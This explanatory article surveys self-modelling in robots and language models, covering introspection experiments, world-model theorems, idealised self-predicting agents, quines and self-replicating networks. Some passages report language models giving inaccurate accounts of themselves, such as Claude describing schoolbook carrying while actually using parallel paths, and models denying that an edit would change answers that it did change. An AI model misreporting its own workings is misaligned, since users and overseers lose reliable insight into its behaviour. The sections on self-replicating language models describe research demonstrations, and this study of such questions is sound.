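# Self-modelling and self-reference in artificial learning systems: can task design induce self-understanding?

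## What does it mean for a learning system to model itself?

In artificial intelligence, self-modelling means that a machine holds information about itself and uses it. A robot arm that predicts where its own gripper will end up is modelling itself, and so is a chatbot that correctly estimates how often it will get a certain kind of question wrong. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a workshop on "self-aware" computer systems in April 2004. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri wrote in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* that researchers were only beginning to understand what the term meant. By 2006 the engineer Hod Lipson and his colleagues had robots that built crude stick-figure simulations of their own bodies. Many newer experiments concern language models, the programs behind chatbots, which answer questions about themselves fluently whether or not they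 have any information to base the answers on.

A robot with a good self-model can work around a damaged arm, and a language model with one could give users an accurate explanation of why it produced an answer. Engineers often describe a robot's body by hand, but nobody knows how to write such a description for a large language model, because even its developers understand little about how it works internally. If a language model has a self-model, it came from training, so it matters which training tasks can produce one.

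### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers. It takes in numbers that represent an image, a text or the angles of a robot's joints, passes them through layers of simple units, and produces a label, a next word or a motor command. Each unit adds up the signals from the previous layer and passes on a result. Each adjustable number, called a weight, sets the strength of one connection between units. The values that the units take while the network processes a particular input are its activations. Because weights are fixed after training while activations change with every input, a question about what a network usually does concerns its weights, and a question about what is happening inside it at a given moment concerns its activations.

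Training sets a network's weights automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, explains that networks learn useful patterns from their training data. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is bad. In a language model's first and longest stage of training, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this a very large number of times on new examples.

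In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output, a person or an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This doesn't require a list of correct outputs. Fine-tuning is any further training of a network that has already learned a good deal, usually on a much smaller and more specific set of examples.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources when there are billions. A low-rank adapter needs fewer. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version most researchers use. It freezes a table of original weights, W₀, and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The network then computes with W₀ + BA. In GPT-3, a language model from 2020, one such table can be 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million weights. Instead of changing all of them, an adapter of rank two trains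 two tables of 24,576 numbers each, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

Adapters also ease the problem that training a model to describe itself changes the model. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained language models to answer questions about their own behaviour. For most tasks they measured that behaviour only once, before training, because they reasoned that an adapter changes a model too little to alter most of it.

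### Body, behaviour, internal states, algorithm

A system could model at least four different things about itself, and success with one of them implies little about the others.

The most tangible thing a learning system can model about itself is its body. Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* describes a robot that built a model of its own shape and movement from video taken by a single ordinary camera. Three neural networks inferred 3D motion from the 2D images. When the researchers simulated damage, such as a bend in the arm, the system detected the change and adjusted the robot's movements to compensate.

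A system could also model its behaviour, meaning what it tends to do in a given situation. Zeng and colleagues tested this by asking language models whether an edit to a question would change their answer. In one test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When the researchers showed each model the edit in a separate query and asked whether it would change the answer, both said no. Models do sometimes describe their own behaviour correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which a model that had learned from examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

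Internal states are harder to check, because the researcher has to know what is in the network before judging its reports. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this by adding a known pattern to the network. He recorded the activations of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 on a text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and used the difference to represent "all caps". He then added that pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In his example, the model reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. This procedure, called concept injection, produced correct reports about 20% of the time at the best settings.

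Finally, a system can model its own algorithm, the steps by which it gets from question to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two paths through the network. One estimates the rough size of the sum while the other works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This account was wrong, but a user who saw only the conversation would have had no reason to doubt it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

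### From self-reference to self-understanding

Self-reference is the least demanding notion in this area. A sentence, program or system refers to itself when it is the object of what it states or computes. Examples are the sentence "This sentence has five words" and a program that prints its own complete text. Neither requires any understanding of what is referred to. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a language model's ability to recognise its own earlier messages in a conversation, and reports this ability in seven of the 25 models tested.

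In self-modification, a system changes its own weights, code or learning rule. It can do this blindly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) borrows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a polymorphic virus, which rewrites its own code without necessarily getting better at anything. The virus needs rules for rearranging its instructions, but no information about what those instructions achieve. It is much harder to determine whether a system could keep *improving* itself without that information.

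A self-model is information inside a system that represents the system and that the system uses to predict, report or act. By this definition, a laptop that stores its battery level and dims the screen when the level drops has a self-model, though a very limited one. Amir and colleagues class tracking battery level as self-monitoring, and reserve the term "explicit self-awareness" for a full self-model that a general reasoning system can use and communicate.

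A system can also have a self-model that it uses to answer questions but not to guide its behaviour. *Self-Awareness*, a 2022 essay, describes a hypothetical text predictor called OracleBot whose training data is full of facts about OracleBot. It answers questions about OracleBot very well, but if it learns that OracleBot ought to do something, it does not do it, because nothing connects the name to its own behaviour.

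Self-understanding requires more than a self-model, and researchers have no agreed definition of it. A reasonable working standard is a self-model that is accurate, specific to the system, caused by what it describes, and usable beyond the task it was trained on.

Suppose a program has a line that accurately prints "Version 2.1". If a programmer rewrites half the code and forgets that line, the program still prints "Version 2.1", because the text never depended on how the program works. Lindsey makes the same point about language models. A model may correctly say, without inspecting its own architecture, that it is based on the transformer, the network design behind most current systems, because its training included that description.

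*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a less obvious case, in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices according to randomly chosen preferences and then asked the models what those preferences were. The models could not have guessed the preferences from common sense, and models without the fine-tuning gave reports almost unrelated to them. Even so, fine-tuning might have stored a fact about the preferences alongside the preferences themselves. The models could then report accurately just by retrieving that fact, as a program can report a version number that was updated along with its code.

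The requirement that a self-model be specific rules out descriptions that would fit any similar system, such as "I sometimes make mistakes." It also guards against mistaking a good source of information for self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a test in which models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.19, while those of a different model reading the same records reached 0.28. Any useful information was in the record, and having produced the record gave the models no advantage in reading it.

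A program can meet every requirement except the last. Suppose it reads its own file, computes a checksum (a short number that depends on every character in the file) and prints it. The number is correct, it belongs to that file, and it changes when the code changes. But the program cannot use the number for anything else, such as predicting which inputs will make it crash or how long it will run. Amir and colleagues borrow another example from the AI pioneer John McCarthy: a self-aware swimming robot could go over its past swimming while it is not swimming, in order to swim better next time, but a fish cannot.

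Lindsey sets a stricter standard, also requiring that the link between a state and the report of it run inside the model. A model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output does not count. This requirement is sensible for claims about introspection, but if it applied to all self-modelling, it would exclude the Columbia robot. That robot learned about its body by watching itself on camera, and its self-model seems no worse as a result.

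These experiments do not settle the separate question of whether any of these systems has conscious experience. Lindsey leaves it aside, and so do Li and colleagues, on the grounds that there is no accepted external test for subjective experience.

### When a task induces a self-model

A task induces a self-model if training on it reliably produces one and training on a matched task does not. The comparison is needed because a language model trained to predict its own answers could improve for other reasons. It may already have had the necessary information and learned only the format of the test, or it may have learned how language models in general answer questions. A matched task would use the same questions, number of examples and format, but with answers from a different model. If training on that task makes the model equally good at predicting itself, the improvement did not depend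 on the answers being its own. The result must also be reliable across training runs, since two runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce models with different habits.

Shortcuts are the main threat to any such inference. Gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever lowers the loss, which may not be what the task's designer had in mind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than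 guessing, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes. Testing only on pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed this, since classifying by position and classifying by shape give the same answers there.

In a self-modelling task, a shortcut is a way of succeeding without the self-knowledge the task was supposed to require. This problem affects robots as much as language models. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a body model can reproduce camera images well and still get the joint geometry wrong. They therefore worked out the joints from separate measurements of the arm tip's position. On a real six-jointed arm, half of their model's predictions of the tip's position were within 6.4 mm of the truth. The arm's nominal description did worse even after calibration, with a median error of 11.7 mm.

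The crudest shortcut for a language model is to make the same prediction every time. Zeng and colleagues point out that if edits change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting that its answer will stay the same. So they subtract the score of a dummy predictor, a simple rule that uses the overall pattern of the model's behaviour and ignores the particular example. A model that always predicts the most common outcome then scores zero.

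The subtraction does not remove subtler shortcuts. A model might have learned from its training data that misleading statements tend to distort language models' answers, and so predict that one will distort its own. Its predictions would often be right on individual examples and would beat the dummy predictor, without using any information specific to itself. Zeng and colleagues accept this. They count a self-report as successful whenever it matches what the model does, so their test does not distinguish a model that draws on its own internal workings from one that relies on hints in the question or on general knowledge of how language models behave.

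## When does solving a task require a self-model?

A system may do well on a self-modelling task by using a shortcut, so success does not prove that it has a self-model. Some mathematical results identify tasks on which no system can do well without holding certain information. Researchers proved these results for models of the outside world, but part of the argument also applies to self-models.

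### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a system in state s and a regulator that responds with an action r. The state and the action together determine an outcome z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, s includes the bird's flight and the wind, r is the hunter's response, and z is where the shot goes.

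Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes spread out. According to their theorem, the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same state in the same way, so its action is a function of the state, r = h(s). They call this a model.

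To prove this, suppose that the most successful regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, and that A is at least as common as B overall. Always producing A in that state would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so the regulator could not have been the most successful. A regulator could still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but that adds complexity for no benefit.

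However, h may be a very poor model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it could assign the same action to every state. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. It counts as a good regulator because the temperature is predictable. If its heater is powerful enough to do this in any weather, the thermostat can leave it on without responding to the weather. The theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state exactly, so it does not show that a regulator has to infer anything.

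*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version of the theorem in which an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. But the observer doesn't have to interpret it this way, and another interpretation with a simpler model may be more useful.

### World models from success at many tasks

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion by using a stricter standard of success, which requires agents to keep making good decisions after their environment changes in a known way. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor can't relearn the job by trying random decisions on patients, and so has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

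Richens and Everitt measure an agent's success by its regret δ, the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. Suppose an agent has no regret under any of a large set of changes to individual variables, or under random mixtures of those changes. For almost all environments, its decisions then reveal the full causal structure of the variables that influence the reward. Richens and Everitt recover this structure by varying the mixture and finding the points at which the agent's decision flips. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to δ.

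This theorem does not cover tasks in which the agent's decision affects the reward by changing the environment. It therefore does not apply to a robot whose movements wear out its own joints, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the theorem to such tasks.

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues does cover agents that act on their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p. The agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a set of such sequences, any one of which it can complete. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The theorem applies to an agent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times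 that of the best possible agent, where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices, even without looking inside it, can estimate each probability p with an error of at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with probability 0.8. An experimenter tells the robot to try ten times and to show by its first action whether it is aiming for at most r successes or more than r. When r is 7, "more than 7" has a 68% chance, so an ideal robot aims for that. When r is 8, "at most 8" has a 62% chance, so the robot switches. An ideal robot would switch at that point only if its gripper worked between about 74% and 84% of the time. The experimenter can therefore estimate the gripper's reliability from the robot's choices, and more attempts would narrow the range.

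For a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 10%, the theorem limits the error on a probability of 0.8 to about 0.04. This limit is much less informative for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the permitted error is about 0.003, so even a very capable agent might treat the event as impossible, including when the event is one of its own failures.

The theorem requires an agent to be competent at every goal in the set, and few real agents are. Richens and colleagues therefore tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

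The theorem does not cover agents whose goals all end after one step. If a robot has two ways to grip a cup and only the next attempt matters, it needs to know only which grip is more likely to work. It will make the same choice whether the probabilities of success are 0.8 and 0.3 or 0.31 and 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's choices. In the ten-attempt task, by contrast, the best choice depends on how large the probability is.

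Later work relaxed several assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to partially observed environments. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumed low average regret instead of competence at every goal.

The world-model theorems are strong because they involve a variety of goals. A single task requires much less information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one reward contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment could need 1,900 separate probabilities.

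They also show only that the information is present in the agent's policy, the rule that determines its choices. Richens and colleagues say their proof does not establish whether the agent uses this information to plan.

### Extending the argument to the agent itself

These theorems are about environments, but an agent's body can be part of its environment. The robot's 80% success rate depends on both its gripper and the cup. If a worn finger reduces the rate to 60%, the best way to achieve some goals changes, and the robot must take the wear into account to keep doing well at all of them. The same applies to a low battery or a tendency to make arithmetic mistakes, if these affect whether the agent achieves its goals.

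Nayebi's results about memory extend this to conditions that the agent cannot currently see. Suppose a robot strained its gripper an hour ago and its camera can't see the damage. An undamaged robot would see the same scene but should make the opposite bet about whether its next grip will work. Nayebi proves that an agent whose memory is the same in both cases must do badly in at least one of them, so to do well in both, the robot has to retain some trace of the damage.

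Some of the 2025 theorem's assumptions fit a self less well than they fit a room. The theorem requires fixed probabilities, but these change as an agent learns and makes fewer mistakes. It also requires that the agent can return to any earlier state, which rules out permanent damage. Including the agent's skill or wear in the description of its state could address the changing probabilities, but a robot that permanently breaks a finger still cannot return to a state in which the finger worked.

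A more serious limitation is that the argument covers only the agent's inputs and outputs. Two robots might make identical choices even though one calculates the cup's position and the other looks it up in a table. The proof uses only the choices, so it recovers the same model from both. Similarly, a language model could accurately predict how often it adds two-digit numbers correctly without representing the fact that it uses two parallel paths to do so.

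A designer could make the algorithm matter, for example by rewarding an agent for predicting how long it will take to solve a puzzle. The agent would then need information about its running time, but it would not need to distinguish between two algorithms that took equally long. Nayebi notes more generally that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states if its goals never depend on the difference.

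### An example: answering or declining

Suppose an agent can answer a question or decline. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 10, and declining always earns 2. If the agent has a probability p of being right, answering earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. This is more than 2 when p is greater than 0.6, so the agent should decline whenever p is below 0.6. Following this rule seems to require the agent to know its own ability.

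Now suppose the test consists of 50 short sums, of which the agent gets 90% right, and 50 long multiplications, of which it gets 30% right. If it answers everything, it earns 200 points on average, the same as if it declines everything. If it answers the sums and declines the multiplications, it earns an average of 8 points per sum and 2 per multiplication, for a total of 500. It can decide which questions to answer from their length alone.

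After training, the rule "decline long questions" no longer depends on what the agent can do, so it is not self-knowledge, even though the agent learned it from its own failures. If someone gave the agent a calculator with which it would get 95% of the multiplications right, it could earn 850 points by answering everything, but it would still earn 500 if it followed the old rule. A programmer could also have copied the rule from another agent that found the same questions difficult. So the rule is neither specific to the agent nor caused by the ability it seems to describe.

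An agent that knew exactly which questions it would get right could answer those 60, decline the other 40, and earn 680 points. A score well above 500 would show that an agent was using something besides length. But the agent might be using another feature of the question, such as the number of carries.

A finer test varies the alternative to answering. In Nayebi's threshold bets, an agent chooses between betting on an event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning the same prize. If the event is that the agent's own answer is right, we can offer it ten tickets in turn, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An ideal agent chooses the bet over three of the tickets when the question is a multiplication, and over nine when it is a sum. Dividing these counts by ten gives its success rates, 0.3 and 0.9. Nayebi proves that this method gives approximately correct probabilities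 for any agent with low average regret on such bets. But the agent could get both numbers from the length of the question.

A better task would remove the cue. Suppose the agent studies 50 word pairs chosen at random from a set of 100. It then sees the first word of all 100 pairs, and for each one must give the partner or decline to answer. Nothing in the questions shows which pairs it studied, so it has to consult its memory. Researchers have evolved small networks that monitor their own memories in tasks of this general kind. But the agent could still take a shortcut by keeping a separate list of the words it had studied and answering whenever a word was on the list. It would then keep answering even after it had forgotten the partners.

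### Idealised agents that predict themselves

Theorists have also studied idealised agents, some of which have a self-model by design rather than learning one because a task requires it. Studying these agents shows what predicting oneself is useful for.

AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, has no self-model. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing what it observes, and it gives more weight to shorter programs and to those that have predicted well. It then considers every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. *Goedel Machines* points out that this generally requires unlimited computation for every new input.

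AIXI could learn that its gripper was weak, because the weakness would affect what it observed. But its own decision-making lies outside the world it is learning about. None of its hypotheses describes AIXI, since each hypothesis is a computer program and no program can compute AIXI. It doesn't need a separate prediction of what it will do later, because it works out its best later actions while choosing its current one.

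Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023 to avoid this search. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as replacing planning with an interaction between a self-model and a model of the environment. The self-model is a weighted collection of policies, each a hypothesis about how the agent behaves. For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It chooses the action with the highest estimate.

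For example, the agent might have to choose between refusing a job, which earns it 4 points, and accepting it, which earns 10 points if it finishes the work tomorrow and nothing otherwise. AIXI accepts, because its best plan includes finishing. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives it only a 30% chance of finishing, it values the job at 3 points and refuses. If it had accepted, it would have finished, because finishing would be the more rewarding action by tomorrow. Its self-model is therefore wrong, but it never finds this out as long as it refuses.

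Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) objects that their proof relied on unjustified assumptions, and proposes that the agent occasionally act at random. In the job example, a random acceptance would give the agent the evidence it lacked.

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions but still treats itself as separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its embedded agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions together with their future observations. An agent's own behaviour can then be evidence about the rest of the world.

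This makes a difference when an agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the copy's will defect, since defecting earns more whatever the copy does. An embedded agent expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. A self-model is useful here because it also models the other agent. However, Meulemans and colleagues build self-prediction into their agents, so their results do not show that training on such tasks would produce it.

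Including the agent among its own hypotheses also creates a circularity. An embedded agent is guaranteed to learn to predict its universe only if that universe is among its hypotheses. But the universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses. With two agents, adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses may change what the second agent does. The second agent's new policy may then be missing from the first agent's hypotheses, and adding it may change what the first agent does.

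The solution is a set of hypotheses that is a fixed point, meaning it already contains the policies of the agents that use it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists, as an alternative to an earlier construction called a reflective oracle. Their predictor can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use it. It also takes every computable universe into account, which no real machine could do.

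## Can a program contain a complete description of itself?

Idealised agents that predict themselves need more computation than any real machine can perform. An ordinary program might have a simpler kind of self-model, a complete copy of its own code, but even this looks impossible at first. Suppose a 100-character program also stores its own text. The program is now 200 characters long, and the stored text describes only half of it. Storing the longer text makes the program longer again, and so on without end.

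### How a quine avoids the regress

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own code. The name comes from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give a two-line example in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name s. The text is a template for the whole program, with a gap marked %r. In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single per cent sign.

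In the second line, s%s fills the gap in s with s itself. The template begins with "s = ", followed by the gap, where Python puts the stored text in quotation marks and writes the line break as \n again. This reproduces the first line of the program. After a line break, the template continues with print(s%%s). Python turns the double per cent sign into a single one, which reproduces the second line.

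The regress never starts because the stored text has a gap where its own description would have to go. The program fills that gap when it runs, using the stored text. A quine therefore contains everything it needs to produce a complete description of itself, though strictly speaking it does not contain the description.

An empty file is an easier way to meet the definition. As *Quines* points out, some systems accept an empty file as a program that does nothing, so its output, also empty, matches its code. An empty program won a prize in the 1994 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, and the rules now forbid empty programs.

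### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can do much more with their own code than print it. His second recursion theorem applies to any computable function f that turns the text of any program into the text of a program, for example by deleting the third line. For every such f, some program e behaves the same as f(e), meaning that on each input, both give the same output or both run forever. The texts of e and f(e) may differ.

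The proof constructs e in four steps.

1. For any program x, let d(x) be the program with these instructions: "Given an input y, run x on the text of x. If this produces a program, run that program on y." We can write down d(x) by putting the text of x into this template, without running x, so d is a computable function that always returns a program.
2. Some program v applies d and then f. Given the text of a program x, it outputs f(d(x)).
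3. Let e be d(v). By the template in step 1, e takes an input y, runs v on the text of v, and runs the resulting program on y.
4. By step 2, running v on the text of v produces f(d(v)), which is f(e). So whatever y is, e does what f(e) does.

The proof uses the same trick as the quine. The template d has a gap for a program, and the proof fills it with a program that operates on its own text.

To get a quine from the theorem, let f(p) be a program that prints the text of p. Then e prints its own text. The same method works for any other computation on a program's text. If g is a procedure that takes a program and an input y, let f(p) be the program that runs g on p and y. Then e, given y, runs g on its own text and y. In effect, a programmer can include the instruction "obtain your own code" in any program, even in a language that has no such instruction. For example, a program can count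 its own characters or compute its own checksum without reading the file that stores it.

A program can even simulate itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that runs its own code on a built-in simulator for a fixed number of steps, which the mathematician Nigel Cutland called "introspection". Without the limit, the program would never stop, because it would first have to finish simulating itself. Even with the limit, the simulation cannot reach the end of the program's run, since that run includes the simulation. A program that has its full code also can't answer every question about its own behaviour, because some are undecidable.

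The theorem also does not guarantee that e does anything useful. Suppose f(p) runs p and adds one to the result. If e produced a number, that number would equal itself plus one, which is impossible. The theorem still holds in this case, because e runs forever and never produces a number.

In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case illustrates the theorem's implications with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror. The robot reads its program in the mirror and copies it onto a board. There is no regress because the copy is outside the robot. Case describes the result as complete but "low level" self-knowledge, and notes that the robot uses this knowledge however its designer built it to.

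### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann met the same regress in the 1940s, when he asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. His lectures and an unfinished manuscript were published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), edited and completed by Arthur Burks. A machine that builds another from a plan needs the whole plan, so it seems it must be more complicated than the machine it builds. In one of von Neumann's designs, machines are patterns on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states. The plan for a machine that fills a rectangle of n cells lists the state of every cell, with punctuation between the entries. This takes more than 2n cells, so the plan cannot fit inside the machine.

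Von Neumann's solution has three working parts and a separate description. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates any description. The controller, C, makes B copy the description and A build the machine, then attaches the copy to the new machine.

If A, B and C are given a description of those three parts, they build a second set and attach a copy of the description to it, so the new machine can do the same. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the new machine gets its description by copying. Von Neumann stressed that this is not circular, because he had specified the three parts to work with any description before he chose which one to give them.

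The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as material to copy. The Python quine likewise uses its stored text both as a template and as the text that fills it. Genes have a similar dual role. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quote the biologist Sydney Brenner's point that the genetic code contains a description of the machinery that carries out its instructions, not the machinery itself.

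Von Neumann rejected the seemingly simpler design in which the machine examines its own parts and copies them directly. Testing a working part could set it off and change the thing being copied, whereas a description stays unchanged. He also thought a machine that tried to derive its description from its own active parts would very likely run into logical paradoxes. Case's robot avoids the practical problem because looking at its program in a mirror does not disturb the program.

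The scheme also allows for inherited changes. Suppose the description includes an extra device, D, which plays no part in reproduction. A random change to the description of D produces a machine with a different D, and that machine passes the change on, whereas a change to the description of A, B or C usually produces a machine that cannot reproduce.

Von Neumann hoped that this would help explain how simple organisms could have more complicated descendants, even though machine tools make only things simpler than themselves. He used "complication" to mean a machine's potential to do things, and admitted that he could not define or measure it. He suggested that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complicated as themselves. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions for the kinds of parts he had in mind.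 Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, based on introspection.

Von Neumann's construction does not prove that such a threshold exists, and he acknowledged that its value would depend on what counts as a part. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, implements the scheme with a constructor of only 143 records, each describing a simple artificial neuron with two inputs. But the constructor runs on a larger, fixed network that carries out much of the process, including reading the records and moving along the description. Norton's computer-checked proofs establish that the constructor rebuilds itself exactly in every generation, including all its weights.

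### Neural networks that output their own weights

Norton designed this network by hand. Chang and Lipson had earlier tried to train a network to reproduce itself by outputting its own weights.

A network cannot easily output all its weights at once, because it has far more weights than outputs. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights. Chang and Lipson therefore made their network output one weight at a time. Its input was a list of 20,100 numbers, one for each weight it had to output, all zero except for a 1 that marked the weight to output.

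The connections from that list to the network's first 100 units would have added about two million weights to report, so Chang and Lipson set these connections at random, kept them fixed and left them out of the task. Even a network with a perfect score would therefore have reported only about 1% of its weights.

The loss was the sum of the squared errors, Σ(f(c) − θ_c)², where θ_c is the weight at position c and f(c) is the network's prediction of it. Training on this loss is unusual because every change to the weights also changes the correct answers. To save computation, Chang and Lipson updated the answers only after each full pass through the weights.

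The loss fell from 90.16 before training to 32.10 after 100 passes, and the typical error on a weight fell from 0.067 to 0.040. A method called regeneration worked much better. It replaces all the weights with the network's own predictions, trains the network for one more pass, and repeats the process. After ten rounds the loss was 0.86 and the typical error was 0.0065.

Part of this improvement may be misleading. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every weight, so it reproduces itself perfectly. Like the empty program, it meets the definition without containing any useful information. Regeneration without training quickly led to this solution. When the network was trained between regenerations, the weights stayed at ordinary sizes, and Chang and Lipson judged the result a genuine, though imperfect, quine. But regeneration tends to shrink the weights, and smaller weights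 lead to smaller errors even if the predictions are no more accurate relative to the size of the weights.

Chang and Lipson then trained a similar network both to report its weights and to recognise handwritten digits. It classified 90.41% of new digits correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits. Its self-predictions improved for the first few passes, then got worse, eventually rapidly, while its digit recognition kept improving. Chang and Lipson compare this to animals that put survival before reproduction. A simpler explanation may be that learning to recognise digits kept changing the weights the network was supposed to predict.

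### Later self-replicating networks

*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that neural network quines don't really replicate themselves, because outside software has to train them and put their predicted weights into a new network. The copies also deteriorate. According to *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025), errors built up over the generations until the networks could no longer do their other task. In 2021 Randazzo and colleagues made replication more stable by copying some weights exactly and training the network to produce nearly the same offspring even when its weights were slightly wrong. Pedersen and colleagues avoid the problem by having ordinary software make an exact copy of each network. The network then generates random changes to the copy, and selection keeps the best performers.

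Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, returned to von Neumann's scheme. A language model cannot normally read its own weights, so Hintze instead gave small models a text to reproduce, a Python program of 1,791 characters. When prompted, a model outputs this program. Outside software then runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it to output the same text. The program specifies how to produce a model that can repeat the cycle, but it does not list any weights.

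Hintze followed one family of models for three generations and sampled 20 offspring texts from each generation. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest contained errors that broke the program. In one case, the new model was saved as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the software could not find it.

Another experiment started with a program that made an exact copy of itself only 5.5% of the time. In a population of 100, selection raised this rate to 92% over 16 generations. Selection only improved a cycle that already worked, and the models did not discover self-replication, because Claude Opus 5.5 had written the original program.

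### Having the code and using it

Kleene's theorem and von Neumann's design prove that a finite system can produce a complete description of itself, but not that training would lead to one. Chang and Lipson's network learned to predict its weights only because the loss rewarded it for doing so, and its predictions got worse when it also had to learn another task.

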